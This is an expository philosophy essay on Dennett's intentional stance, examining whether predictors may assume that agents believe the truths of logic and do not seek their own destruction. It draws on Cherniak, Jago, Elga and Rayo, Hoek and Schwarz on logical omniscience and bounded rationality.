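# Predicting agents by assuming that they obey logic and do not seek their own destruction

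## What the intentional stance assumes about logic and survival

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor ascribes beliefs and desires to it, and then expects it to do whatever makes sense in the light of them. People do this to one another all day, mostly without noticing. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), gave the method its name and tried to work out what its users have to assume. (The word "intentional" comes from the philosophy of mind, where a state is intentional if it is about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. That is a wider notion than doing a thing on purpose.)

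Two of the assumptions are so basic that Dennett expected them to hold even for creatures on another planet: the creatures believe the truths of logic, and they do not normally want their own destruction. But people contradict themselves and overlook what follows from their own beliefs, some people want to die, and nothing with a finite brain could believe every consequence of everything it believes. These problems raise the question of whether a predictor can rely on the two assumptions, and in what form.

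### A chess computer and three ways to predict it

Dennett considers someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. A player who knows the program can work out the move by following its instructions. Dennett calls this the design stance. The player needs to know what each part of the machine is for, but not what it is made of. A part can be as large as a routine that generates strategies or as small as a transistor. The prediction will be correct as long as nothing breaks.

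In the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle the player could trace the effects of every input through the circuits, but a computer has too many variables for this to be feasible. People use the physical stance mainly when something has gone wrong, as when they predict, without reading the program, that an unplugged machine will not answer.

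By 1971 the best chess programs had become so complicated that even their designers could not predict their moves by following the program. A player's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the machine to make it. This is the intentional stance. A player who takes it assumes that nothing in the machine will break and also that its design is optimal, so that it will find the rational move.

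"Rational" here is relative to the machine's goals, constraints and information, including any misinformation. If the computer has data on the player's inability to see four moves ahead, or on a weakness for trading knights against bishops, its best move may change, and the forecast must change too. Dennett admits that such forecasts are precarious. The player may not know the machine's information and goals, the position may not have a single best move, or the player may be worse than the machine at finding it. The last case is now normal, since today's programs beat every human player. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) adds that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering, so the intentional stance narrows the possibilities even when it cannot single out a move.

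In 1971 Dennett dismissed the question of whether the computer really has beliefs, because the calculation is the same whether we call them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he went further and held that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts. On that view, a breakdown of the assumptions affects whether an agent has definite beliefs, as well as how well we can predict it. Where people seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves, he says, there is no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs and desires they have.

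### The steps of the method

*True Believers* also gives the procedure in order:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The "ought" refers to what a well-designed agent in that position would believe and want, not to a moral duty. For beliefs, Dennett's working rule is to ascribe all the truths that bear on the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. Someone sitting in a room could easily find out the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, but has no interest in it, so the predictor ascribes no belief about it. Following the rule ascribes slightly too many beliefs, since people forget even important things.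 The rule also leaves out false beliefs, so the predictor must explain how each of those arose, mostly from true ones. For example, a man mistakenly believes that there is a snake on the barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one there and that he is sitting less than a yard from the stool.

The predictor starts by assuming that the agent wants a few basic things: survival first, and also absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Nobody needs a further reason for wanting these, so mentioning one usually ends a string of "why?" questions. The predictor attributes other desires as means to these. A desire that harms the agent needs a special explanation, just as a false belief does.

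The logic assumption enters the method at step 1, because Dennett takes perfect rationality to mean believing everything one's beliefs imply and no contradictory pair. This includes believing every logical truth, since a logical truth follows from anything. The survival assumption enters at step 3.

One of Dennett's own stories depends on both assumptions, although he tells it to show what a pure physicist would miss. An Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone and learns that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and should pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull up in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian who predicts everything by physics makes the same forecast, but has to calculate, among much else, how the car slows at an intersection five miles away and so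 avoids a collision. The Earthling doesn't need to know about the intersection, because a driver who wants to stay alive will brake wherever necessary. And a driver who means to bring wine, has none in the car and believes that shops sell it will conclude that the trip must include a shop.

### The creatures on the distant planet

In 1971, Dennett used a thought experiment to explain when a predictor should expect the intentional stance to work. Travellers reach a distant planet and find things that move about, multiply, decay and apparently react to events, but are otherwise as unlike human beings as the reader cares to imagine. He argues that the travellers can predict these things by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, provided they have reason to think that the things evolved by natural selection. Selection will have left creatures that respond to at least some of the more common events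 around them in ways that help the species propagate.

The travellers therefore begin with the environment. They find out what would harm or help the creatures, given the creatures' constitution rather than their own. From this they estimate which goals, with which weights, would best serve the creatures' needs, what information would help in pursuing those goals, and what behaviour would suit the circumstances. These estimates stay open to revision. The travellers then ascribe the corresponding beliefs and desires and start predicting.

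Dennett points out that ascribing beliefs and desires from behaviour is circular. Standing under a tree in the rain is a sign that a man believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and it is a sign that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. For the creatures, the predictor can base these ascriptions on regularities in their behaviour, the assumption that selection has designed them well, and what they demonstrably need to survive. Survival is therefore both a desire that the predictor ascribes and a need that serves as one of the few fixed points for ascribing any belief or desire.

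The creatures may not eat, sleep, run or hide, and the travellers can carry over from Earth only the categories of rationality, perception and action. Dennett says it is a tricky question whether the creatures would share any particular human belief or desire, and he ventures only two points. Because the creatures are rational, we may take it that they believe the truths of logic, as we do, but "we cannot suppose that they normally desire their own destruction".

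The two halves of that sentence have different grounds. Whether the creatures are rational is a question about the planet, and natural selection is the reason to expect that they are. (The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, doubts that selection ensures rationality.) But treating the creatures as rational already includes treating them as believing in logic, so the travellers need no further observations for that step. Dennett refers to W. V. Quine, who argued that a translator will find our logical connectives in any translatable language, since a translation that has its speakers assent to plain contradictions is a bad one. Dennett also argues that the logic assumption is needed for predictive power, because without it nothing rules out the forecast that the agent will do something utterly stupid.

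None of this supports the assumption that agents do not seek their own destruction, since an agent could want to destroy itself and reason faultlessly about how to do it. There is some reason to expect few such agents, because lineages whose members sought death would mostly have left no descendants for the travellers to meet. But this support is weak, since selection favours survival only so far as it helps propagation.

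The chess computer helps separate the two assumptions, because it is rational in Dennett's sense but did not evolve. To predict its moves, an opponent must assume that it draws consequences, but need not assume that it wants to go on existing. Its goals are things like checkmate, winning pieces and defence, and a program that erased itself after every game could play exactly the same chess. Dennett later restated his principles and included one on which intentional systems desire survival and procreation. Stich quotes it with the words "naturally evolved" in square brackets before "intentional systems". This qualification is needed because the chess computer is an intentional system that need not have those desires.

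### Strict and default readings

Each assumption can be read strictly or as a default. On the strict reading, agents always believe what follows from their beliefs and never want their own destruction. On the default reading, the predictor starts from each assumption and drops it where the evidence goes against it.

One of Stich's examples shows the difference between holding the survival assumption strictly and holding it as a default. Jones, a successful writer in good health with many friends and admirers, says he wants to die and then takes his own life. A strict predictor cannot ascribe that wish to him, whatever he says, and has to look for some other desire behind the act. Someone who held the assumption as a default would also have predicted at first that Jones would not kill himself, but could revise that prediction once he said he wanted to die.

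Dennett's 1971 wording supports reading the survival assumption as a default, because he wrote "normally". But taken literally, denying that the creatures normally desire their own destruction leaves open that they desire it fairly often, or that they do not care either way. Predicting that a creature will run from a fire requires a stronger premise, that it normally wants to survive. *True Believers* supplies that premise by listing survival among people's basic desires. The desire is still a default there, because Dennett has the predictor ascribe the list "on a first pass" and allows for detrimental desires when a special story explains them.

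In Dennett's 1971 paper, the sentence about the planet does not qualify the logical truths with "normally", so by itself it reads as strict. Two pages later, Dennett loosens the requirement by saying that an ideally rational system would believe every logical truth, but "any actual Intentional system will be imperfect", so no predictor has to ascribe them all. He compares this to a chess player who starts with a high regard for the computer's rationality and lowers the estimate wherever its play reveals flaws.

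Near the end of the paper, Dennett takes a stricter position. Following a suggestion from John Vickers, he considers, for each agent *S*, the set *T* of transformations that lead from one of its beliefs to another. If *S* were ideally rational, *T* would contain every valid inference. For a real agent, *T* contains fewer, but it cannot be empty, or *S* would not count as a believer at all. Dennett sees no principled way to decide where the right set lies between these extremes. He compares writing a permitted amount of error into the theory of belief to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves counts as legal. If a population of poor players averages three unnoticed illegal moves a game, they are still playing ordinary chess but breaking its rules.

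The comparison suggests a way to reconcile the two strands. The logic assumption has no exceptions as a standard for believers, but it has many as a forecast of what they will do. Similarly, the rules of chess strictly forbid moving a rook diagonally, but a beginner may still do it. Dennett holds that anyone who wants to predict how believers actually behave, including their lapses, must stop talking about belief and move down to the design stance or the physical stance. A predictor may therefore lower the estimate of an agent's rationality, but each reduction moves the prediction further from the intentional stance.

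*True Believers* takes the more relaxed, default reading. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and "revises downward". Dennett says that no one is perfectly rational, but he gives no rule for how far to revise. He sets aside the "particularly knotty problems" raised by irrational agents and by agents with finite powers of inference. Stich finds a "hard line" and a "soft line" in Dennett, often within a single paper, which are close to the strict and default readings. He objects to both.

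### What "coherent" can mean

In 1971 Dennett denies that either a system for producing false beliefs or a person who sincerely avows beliefs that contradict each other can be coherently described in terms of belief. The meaning of "coherent" matters here, because the assumptions about logic and survival might pass one test of coherence and fail another.

The most familiar test is whether the ascriptions contradict each other or the evidence. If the predictor insists that the person who professes contradictory beliefs is rational, he cannot mean what he says, and the predictor has to discount his word, which is normally the best evidence of what he believes. If the predictor takes him at his word, his beliefs are irrational, and the reason for ascribing beliefs to him in the first place is in doubt. The logic and survival assumptions do not themselves contradict each other, since one concerns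 how beliefs fit together and the other concerns a single desire, and it is easy to describe an agent that satisfies both. But they can conflict when combined with another of Dennett's rules, that the predictor ascribes a desire for whatever the agent believes to be the best means to its ends. If a parent wants above all to save its young and realizes that it can do so only by dying, this rule gives it a desire for its own death, which the strict survival assumption excludes. If the survival assumption is only a default, the predictor can let one desire outweigh the other.

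A set of ascriptions can be free of contradiction and still be useless to a predictor with limited time. To expect the rational act, the predictor has to find it, and a chess player who is weaker than the machine cannot. Dennett answers the worry that a rational agent would have infinitely many implications to believe by saying that the predictor cares only about the ones relevant to the agent's predicament at that moment. This lets the predictor ignore irrelevant implications, but it helps less when nobody can tell which ones are relevant without working them out. In chess, the implication that decides the game may lie a dozen moves deep. Dennett also concedes that as a predictor removes more and more logical truths from a creature's beliefs, prediction becomes "more and more cumbersome and undecidable".

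A violation of logic undermines prediction far more than an agent's wish to die. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. So if the predictor admits one contradictory pair of beliefs and still assumes that the agent believes whatever follows, the predictor must conclude that the agent believes everything, and no act is less reasonable for it than any other. If an agent turns out to want its own death, the predictor can still rely on its other beliefs and desires. A friend of Jones could still have predicted that he would answer his letters and keep his appointments that week. The travellers on the distant planet would be worse off than the friend, because they worked out the creatures' other goals from what the creatures need in order to survive. If survival turned out not to be among the goals, they would have to work out the rest again from behaviour alone.

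## Deciding how much logic to credit the agent with

Dennett argues for the logic assumption with the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. Anyone watching knows it will go right. To predict this, the watcher assumes the mouse believes that there is a cat to the left and that, if there is a cat to the left, it had better not go left. These beliefs lead to no action unless the mouse combines them, so the watcher must also credit it with *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q".

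Dennett generalizes from this. He argues that if a thing doesn't believe what follows from its beliefs, it could do "something utterly stupid", and a predictor who cannot rule that out has "no predictive power at all".

Dennett admits that there is something bizarre about a mouse pondering a list of tautologies, but his argument does not require the mouse to do this. The predictor can ascribe to it either the belief that if A then B or a habit of inferring B from A, and make the same predictions. But at least some of the mouse's logic has to consist in what it does with its beliefs, for a reason Dennett takes from Lewis Carroll. If *modus ponens* were just another belief, the mouse would need a further rule to apply it, and if that rule were also a belief, it would need yet another, without end.

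### From some consequences to all of them

To behave as forecast, the mouse needs to make only one inference. A mouse that could make no harder inference would be exactly as predictable at the mousehole as one that could prove every theorem of arithmetic. The example therefore shows only that an agent must draw the consequences on which each forecast depends, even though the phrase "what follows from" its beliefs could also mean all the consequences of all its beliefs.

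The remark about predictive power is also too strong. Suppose a mouse draws the right conclusion nine times out of ten. The predictor can't rule out that it will walk up to the cat, but can still predict that it will go for the cheese and usually be right. Dennett makes this kind of forecast himself in the same paper, saying that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The rest might mishear, refuse to cooperate or make a slip of the tongue.

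Dennett concedes that no actual agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. But he still has the predictor start from an agent that does, and subtract. To see how much there is to subtract, it helps to write the assumption out. Let B(p) mean that the agent believes p. The central axiom is

B(p) ∧ B(p → q) → B(q)

or in words, whoever believes p, and believes that p implies q, also believes q. Logicians call it K. Now add the rule that the agent believes every logical truth, and suppose that some conclusion q follows from the agent's beliefs p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Then the long conditional

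p₁ → (p₂ → … (pₙ → q))

is a logical truth, so the agent believes it. Since it also believes p₁, the axiom lets us strip off p₁ and leaves the agent believing the rest. After n such steps only q remains, and the agent believes q. Its beliefs therefore have the property of deductive closure: they contain everything that follows logically from them. An agent like this, which believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs, is logically omniscient.

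The added rule follows from a natural picture of belief in the logic that the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), though it may look like cheating because it already gives the agent infinitely many beliefs. On this picture, to believe something is to rule out the possibilities in which it is false. The agent believes p if p is true in every possible world that its beliefs leave open, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. Every such world obeys logic, so a logical truth is true in all of them and the agent believes it. If p and p → q are both true in all the open worlds, so is q, and the agent believes q too. As long as at least one world stays open, the agent believes no contradictions. The philosopher Mark Jago observes in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* that treating an agent as a perfect reasoner goes hand in hand with describing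 its beliefs by possible worlds.

Hintikka did not think that people are like this. He wrote that his axioms fit our world only to the extent that it resembles a world in which everyone follows the consequences of what they know as far as they lead. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1981) comments, "That is, not at all", in *Minimal Rationality*, the paper that did most to develop an alternative.

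### Why no bounded agent can comply

A bounded agent has finite time, memory and computing power. Every animal and every computer is bounded, and Cherniak points out that a creature that could use the whole galaxy's resources until the heat death of the universe would be too. A bounded agent can't store all the consequences of its beliefs, because there are infinitely many. Most are also too long for anyone to state in a lifetime.

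An agent could avoid storing the consequences if it could tell on demand whether a given sentence is one of them. In the 1930s, however, the logician Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can do this for every sentence of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". A systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but if there isn't, the search may go on forever without revealing that. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, reports with some surprise that he could find no earlier discussion of whether the philosophers' ideal agent is supposed to do what no algorithm can.

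Church's theorem doesn't apply to the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not", where a truth table always gives an answer. So Cherniak considers how much work an agent would need to do just to check, with a truth table, that its beliefs are consistent in this logic. The table has one line for each combination of truth values for the independent propositions. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ lines, so each new proposition doubles the work.

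Cherniak imagines an ideal computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. With a proton 10⁻¹³ cm across and light travelling 3 × 10¹⁰ cm a second, each line takes about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Cherniak takes the universe to be 20 billion years old, or 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, which is enough time to check about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines. The table for 137 propositions has 1.7 × 10⁴¹ lines, so a computer that started at the big bang would just have finished it. The table for 138 has 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines, and the computer would be little more than halfway through. Using the current estimate of the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, lowers the limit by only one proposition.

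Programs that skip most of the truth table can check far more than 138 beliefs for contradictions, although some sets are too hard for them. But the same article roughly estimates that a human mind holds two million memories of particular events, plus a few hundred thousand words, concepts, facts and goals. An agent could not keep all of that free of contradiction by brute force.

Dennett's best reply is that the predictor only cares about consequences relevant to the agent's situation. Cherniak formulates a similar condition, on which an agent draws every sound inference that seems useful given its own beliefs and desires. This is much weaker than deductive closure, since it lets the agent ignore infinitely many pointless consequences, but it's still too strong. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. When Cherniak wrote, nobody had proved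 or refuted it, and many people had wanted all their lives to know whether it followed from the accepted axioms of arithmetic, so it was clearly relevant to them. If it does follow, a predictor using this condition would have had to forecast that these people would soon prove it and publish the proof, or else deny that they accepted the axioms.

In a story of Stich's where more is at stake, Oscar is a safety engineer whose job is to stop operations that might cause an explosion. He lets an operation go ahead and there is an explosion. Three years later an expert tells a board of inquiry that Oscar's data logically entailed a certain equation, which every competent safety engineer knows to be a sign of trouble. Oscar's defence is that showing this entailment took a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved only six months after the accident. Anyone who had credited Oscar with all the relevant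 consequences of what he knew would have predicted that he would halt the operation. A board that reasoned this way would have had to suspect that he never saw the data or that he wanted the explosion.

Stich compares Oscar with Otto, who had to memorize a short list of instructions, including one to order an evacuation if the red light flashed. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. We would not accept the excuse that he knew the instruction and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Unlike with Oscar, we look for a hidden motive or doubt that he had learned the list. Both men failed to act on something that followed from what they believed (or were supposed to believe), but it was harder to see in Oscar's case. According to Stich, Quine, whom Dennett had cited as an ally, likewise treats only an *obvious* inconsistency as a sign that the interpreter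 has gone wrong.

### Minimal rationality

If predictors can't demand all the consequences, might they demand none? Cherniak calls the simplest theory of this kind the assent theory: an agent believes exactly those statements that it would affirm. It could then hold any number of contradictions and infer nothing from any of its beliefs. Suppose such an agent believes that it is raining, and that if it rains the dam will break. It knows that it is below the dam and would drown. It never concludes that the dam will break, so it has no reason to run, and if it does run, that is only a whim. An observer who knew all its beliefs would have no idea what it was going to do. (Cherniak stipulates that the agent is not suicidal. Without that, even a perfect logician might stay where it was, so the forecast that it will run needs the survival assumption too.)

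Cherniak argues for a middle position by ruling out both extremes. People predict one another by ascribing beliefs and desires. If having beliefs required ideal rationality, no human being would have any to ascribe, and if it required no rationality at all, the ascriptions would predict nothing. The condition people actually use must therefore lie in between. Under this condition, called minimal rationality, an agent with given beliefs and desires would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to it, and would remove some of the inconsistencies that arose among its beliefs. Cherniak adds that the agent must also avoid enough of the actions that make no sense given its beliefs, because a creature that moved at random would eventually do some of the sensible things for any set of beliefs ascribed to it.

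He also argues that perfection would be a bad goal even for an agent that could get closer to it, because every inference takes time and there is usually something more urgent to do. An agent below the dam that stopped to work out everything else that followed from its beliefs would drown. So a bounded agent that wants to live has to skip most inferences, and a predictor who assumes it wants to survive should expect it to skip them.

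Ruling out both perfect logic and no logic leaves an enormous range between them. By the bare definition, a creature that manages only one inference in its life and a creature that misses only one are both minimally rational. Dennett made this complaint in 1971, when he asked what could guide the choice of a standard below perfection and compared any such standard to an Official Tolerance Rule for illegal moves in chess.

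Cherniak answers that psychology can guide this decision. A predictor needs a theory of feasible inference, which ranks inferences by how hard the agent finds them. People find it much easier to get from "if p then q" to "if not q then not p" than from ∃x∀y(Fx → Gy) to ∀xFx → ∀xGx, so a predictor should expect the first inference but not count on the second. The predictor also needs a theory of memory, because an agent can't make even an easy inference if the premises never come to mind together. In Cherniak's example, a trumpeter believes that the noise always annoys the landlord and that they are making it now. If they have both beliefs in mind, it would be very strange for them not to conclude that the landlord is going to be annoyed. If one of the beliefs is merely stored in memory, missing the conclusion is ordinary. Cherniak therefore applies a stricter standard to the beliefs an agent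 has in mind at the moment than to the rest.

An example of Stich's shows why both theories are necessary. An astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends the craft into a spin. Perhaps the astronaut made a mistake in a long calculation by hand. Or perhaps the arithmetic was right but left out the pull of a nearby asteroid that the astronaut could see through the window. A theory of feasible inference would lead us to expect mistakes in long calculations, but it would not explain the omission of the asteroid, which is a failure to bring a known fact to mind.

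This is a good answer to the charge that any standard below perfection must be arbitrary, because we can find out how difficult an inference is for a given kind of agent. But it also partly supports Dennett, who held that we must go down to the design stance to predict the lapses of actual believers. A theory of what human memory brings to mind, and when, is knowledge of how human beings work. Cherniak's predictor still talks about beliefs and desires, but could not have predicted the astronaut's error from them alone.

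The travellers on the distant planet would need such a theory but lack one. They may assume that the creatures draw some inferences, but not that the creatures find the same inferences easy as humans do. Cherniak says it is easy to imagine believers whose memory works differently, and he leaves open whether there is any inference, even *modus ponens*, that every believer must be able to make. *The Universality of Logic* disagrees, arguing that all rational creatures share certain logical abilities, so a ranking that makes those abilities too difficult could not be true of any rational creature. If that is right, the travellers can assume a small core of logic before they observe anything, which is close to what Dennett claimed but much less than deductive closure.

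### Why the predictor cannot just assume the obvious consequences

Crediting an agent with only the *obvious* consequences of its beliefs doesn't work, at least if the agent has a single body of beliefs and draws all of the obvious consequences. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) gives a short proof in terms of degrees of confidence. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. A sensible agent is never less confident of a statement than of something that obviously entails it. So it is at least as confident of A₂ as of A₁, at least as confident of A₃ as of A₂, and so on, which means it must be at least as confident of Aₙ as of A₁. But many long proofs consist entirely of obvious steps, so an agent that respects each step must also respect the result, however surprising it is.

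Cherniak's own condition avoids this problem because it requires only some of the useful inferences, so an agent may stop anywhere along the chain. But this makes the condition vague. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Daniel Hoek (2024) takes up Cherniak's project and tries to make it more precise. He suggests counting an inference as direct only if it takes the agent no effort, since a thousand such inferences would still take none. The best candidate is inferring one half of a conjunction from the whole. Someone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped already believes that tigers are striped, and hardly has to infer it.

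Even this modest rule credits the agent with too much logic if we describe beliefs by the possible worlds they leave open. Suppose p entails q. Then "p" and "p and q" are true in exactly the same worlds, so on that description they are the same belief. Anyone who believes p therefore believes "p and q", and by the rule also believes q. Since q could be any consequence of p, the agent is again credited with believing all of them. For example, if Joe believes that a box contains thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each, he must also believe that it contains 156 eggs, even though he has never done the multiplication. Hoek concludes that we should give up the idea that logically equivalent beliefs are always the same belief, but adds that this is not enough by itself. Theories that treat beliefs as sentences can separate the two beliefs about eggs, but they still need a criterion for which inferences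 are direct, and Hoek finds that the criterion tends to be arbitrary or vague.

### Jago's objection to revising downwards

*True Believers* tells the predictor to begin by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, then revise downwards. Jago asks what the predictor should measure and how to tell when to stop revising. Suppose a student sits a first-year logic exam, wants to do well and believes that one should give true answers. The method starts by predicting a nearly perfect score, which few students get. The predictor must then lower the estimate of the student's logic, which requires some scale of logical ability, and Jago examines two.

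One measure of an agent's logical competence comes from Hintikka, with models that the logician Veikko Rantala worked out. It treats the world as an urn containing the individuals that a sentence can be about. Reading "everyone has a friend whom nobody dislikes" takes three draws from the urn, one for the person, one for the friend and one for the possible enemy. The depth of a sentence is the number of draws nested inside one another, here three. In ordinary logic the contents of the urn stay the same. In Rantala's models they can change after a certain number of draws, so contradictory sentences can come out true if they are deep enough for the change to matter. An agent of competence d treats as possible every model in which the urn stays constant for at least d draws. It therefore judges every sentence up to depth d correctly but may misjudge deeper ones. The predictor can start with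 a very high d and lower it until the forecasts fit.

Jago has two objections. First, a sentence built only from "and", "or" and "not" involves no draws, so the urn cannot change and the agent gets every such sentence right, however low the predictor sets d. The agent would therefore pass Cherniak's truth-table test for 138 propositions or any larger number. Second, a single number is the wrong kind of measure because people are not equally good at everything. A mathematician who has spent months on one theorem can follow very complex reasoning about it but be no better than anyone else in another field. The same mathematician may also prove a hard theorem and then struggle with a corollary that is no deeper.

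The other scale counts steps of justification. The agent's beliefs are treated as a network in which some support others, and the scale measures how far each belief lies from the ones that support it. The predictor then removes the most remote beliefs first. Jago finds the same fault here, since an agent follows some lines of thought much further than others. He adds that a belief may have more than one possible justification. An agent that believes p, q and "if p then q" may have got q from the other two by *modus ponens*, or may have got the conditional from q. So the predictor can't tell how much reasoning the agent did.

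Jago's own proposal is to start with a lower bound on what an agent believes and add to it. The lower bound consists of what the agent says or shows that it accepts, plus the everyday truths that are obvious to its senses. The upper bound consists of everything to which these beliefs commit it, and its actual beliefs lie somewhere between the two. Jago wants a logic for commitments in which a contradiction does not imply everything, so that one inconsistency doesn't commit the agent to every absurdity.

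Jago draws a tree to work out how much logic to credit the agent with. The root contains the beliefs in the lower bound, and each branch adds one new belief at a time by one step of inference. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. She thinks that black clouds mean rain and that umbrellas keep people dry. She sees black clouds and doesn't want to get wet. The beliefs that explain why she took the umbrella are a few steps up the tree, so the predictor credits her with reasoning to that depth and no further. The explanation doesn't require her to believe every tautology.

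Jago's method avoids crediting people with absurd amounts of logic, but it's less clear that it provides the measure that Dennett lacked. Jago finds the right depth by looking for the shallowest beliefs that explain what the agent did. To make a new forecast, the predictor must assume that the agent will reason to about the same depth next time. That is the uniform competence that Jago criticized in Hintikka, as he recognizes. His remedy is to ignore branches that wander off the subject (from icy pavements to the ethics of murder, for example). This requires the predictor to set a second number, for how relevant an inference has to be, in addition to the one for depth.

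The tree also allows an odd case. If both of the mouse's beliefs about the cat first appear at the chosen depth, the conclusion lies one step deeper. The modelled mouse then believes "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" but doesn't believe that it had better not go left. Jago accepts such cases and compares them to the sharp line that someone might draw between red and orange in a series of colour patches. In practice, a predictor who has seen mice avoid cats will choose the next depth up. But then the evidence about mice, rather than the idea of belief alone, rules out the stupid act.

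### Contradictions without chaos

Agents also hold conflicting beliefs, which are a worse problem for a predictor than consequences the agent fails to draw. If an agent's beliefs are deductively closed and two of them contradict each other, the agent believes everything. One solution is to suppose that the agent has several bodies of belief and uses different ones on different occasions. Elga and Rayo trace this idea to David Lewis's *Logic for equivocators* (1982) and Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984).

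An example from Hoek shows the need for it. Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but he has never connected the two facts. When someone asks whether he is free on Wednesday evening, he looks in his diary, finds nothing, and concludes that he is. His beliefs are now inconsistent, but anyone who knows him can still predict what he will do. If a friend suggests the cinema on Wednesday, he will accept. If his sister reminds him to buy Sarah a present, he will buy it by Wednesday. Each act makes sense given the beliefs he is using at the time, and the explosion never happens because he never uses both sets of beliefs in one piece of reasoning. In symbols, one set contains p and another contains not-p, but none contains "p and not-p".

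Elga and Rayo turn this into a theory of decision. Their basic example is a crossword clue that asks for an English word ending in MT. Two people both know the word "dreamt", can spell it, would use it correctly in an essay, and would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT. But only one of them can solve the clue. A list of what each person knows would not distinguish them, because they differ in which tasks make that knowledge available. So Elga and Rayo describe an agent by an *access table*. Each row pairs a kind of situation with the probabilities the agent acts on in it, and the agent does whatever has the highest expected value according to those probabilities. An agent whose table has a single row is the traditional ideal agent.

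The table also gets around the paper's own proof about chains of obvious steps. No single row has to respect every obvious entailment any more, because an agent needs to respect an entailment only in situations where it has the sentences concerned in mind. In one of the paper's stories, Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty arranges for Watson to be offered a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a disguised contradiction, in which one part amounts to "it is sunny", another to "it is windy", and a third to "it is not both". Watson doesn't see this at once, and if he decides in a hurry he may well pay. But if he takes the sentence apart, each part he attends to gives him a little more logical information, which he carries over to the other rows, until he gives the sentence probability zero and turns down the bet. To predict what Watson will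 do, the predictor therefore needs to know whether he will stop to think.

They treat Gottlob Frege, who built a system of logic that turned out to be inconsistent, the same way. Frege understood his axioms well and could take each obvious step from them in some situation, but nothing led him to combine the steps that produce the contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Because the axioms were inconsistent, they implied every sentence in classical logic, but his colleagues would have had no reason to expect him to assert that two and two make five.

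Divided beliefs need not be a defect. Elga and Rayo draw on Cherniak (1983), who argued that a creature with a large memory needs a small store of active beliefs that it can search quickly. Different circumstances will bring different beliefs into the store, so the creature will struggle to notice a conflict between two beliefs that it seldom has in mind together.

Elga and Rayo acknowledge in a footnote that if the situations in the table are too finely divided, the table becomes a laundry list of things that the agent is disposed to do. The predictor could then explain any failed forecast by adding a row. If Joe accepts the invitation to the cinema, the predictor can say he was in his diary state of mind, and if he refuses, that he was in his birthday state of mind. If an agent may always have one more row, then for all we can tell it might do something utterly stupid, which is what Dennett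 feared. So the theory predicts only as well as the predictor can tell beforehand which row the agent will be using. That is fairly easy with Joe, because questions about his free evenings send him to his diary, but harder with the crossword, because the relevant situation is simply one in which "dreamt" has come to mind.

Even within a row, the theory may credit the agent with too much logic. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo the case of a poker player wondering whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The player correctly puts the chances at 4 in 52 and 13 in 52, with 1 in 52 for the ace of hearts. The theory then requires the player to put the chance of "an ace or a heart" at exactly 16 in 52, but plenty of sensible players would get that wrong. Elga and Rayo reply that theirs is a toy model, and that a realistic account of what ordinary people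 find obvious would be too messy for a concise mathematical description.

Hoek thinks that beliefs are answers to questions, connected by subject matter in what he calls a web of questions, rather than held in separate compartments. On his view, agents miss consequences of their beliefs because they fail to ask the right question. Sometimes they lack the concepts for it. King William III, for example, believed that he could avoid war with France, but had no view about nuclear war. Sometimes the question is too big, and sometimes it doesn't occur to them. A predictor can therefore look for which questions the agent has reason to ask.

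In his 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Wolfgang Schwarz finds divided belief states promising but too crude. He describes himself as a poor chess player who makes a move that lets his opponent mate him in two. Someone could explain the mate to him step by step: the bishop can go here, then he has only two replies, and each of them loses. He would already know each step. But the facts were not in separate compartments either, since a player like this can combine two or three of them and act on the result, and fails only when there are seven or eight. Schwarz thinks the trouble lies in getting information out of memory in the form the task requires. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* similarly distinguishes an agent whose beliefs are divided from one that has difficulty processing its representations.

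Schwarz also doubts whether a better model is possible at the level of belief. Which facts a person recalls in time may depend on details of the brain that follow no simple pattern when described as beliefs and probabilities. If so, part of what Dennett said in 1971 was right. A predictor could learn from experience that this player overlooks long bishop moves, or that Joe never checks his diary against what he knows about his friends' birthdays, but could not have worked this out by reasoning about what they believe and want.

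## Deciding whether to credit the agent with a wish to survive

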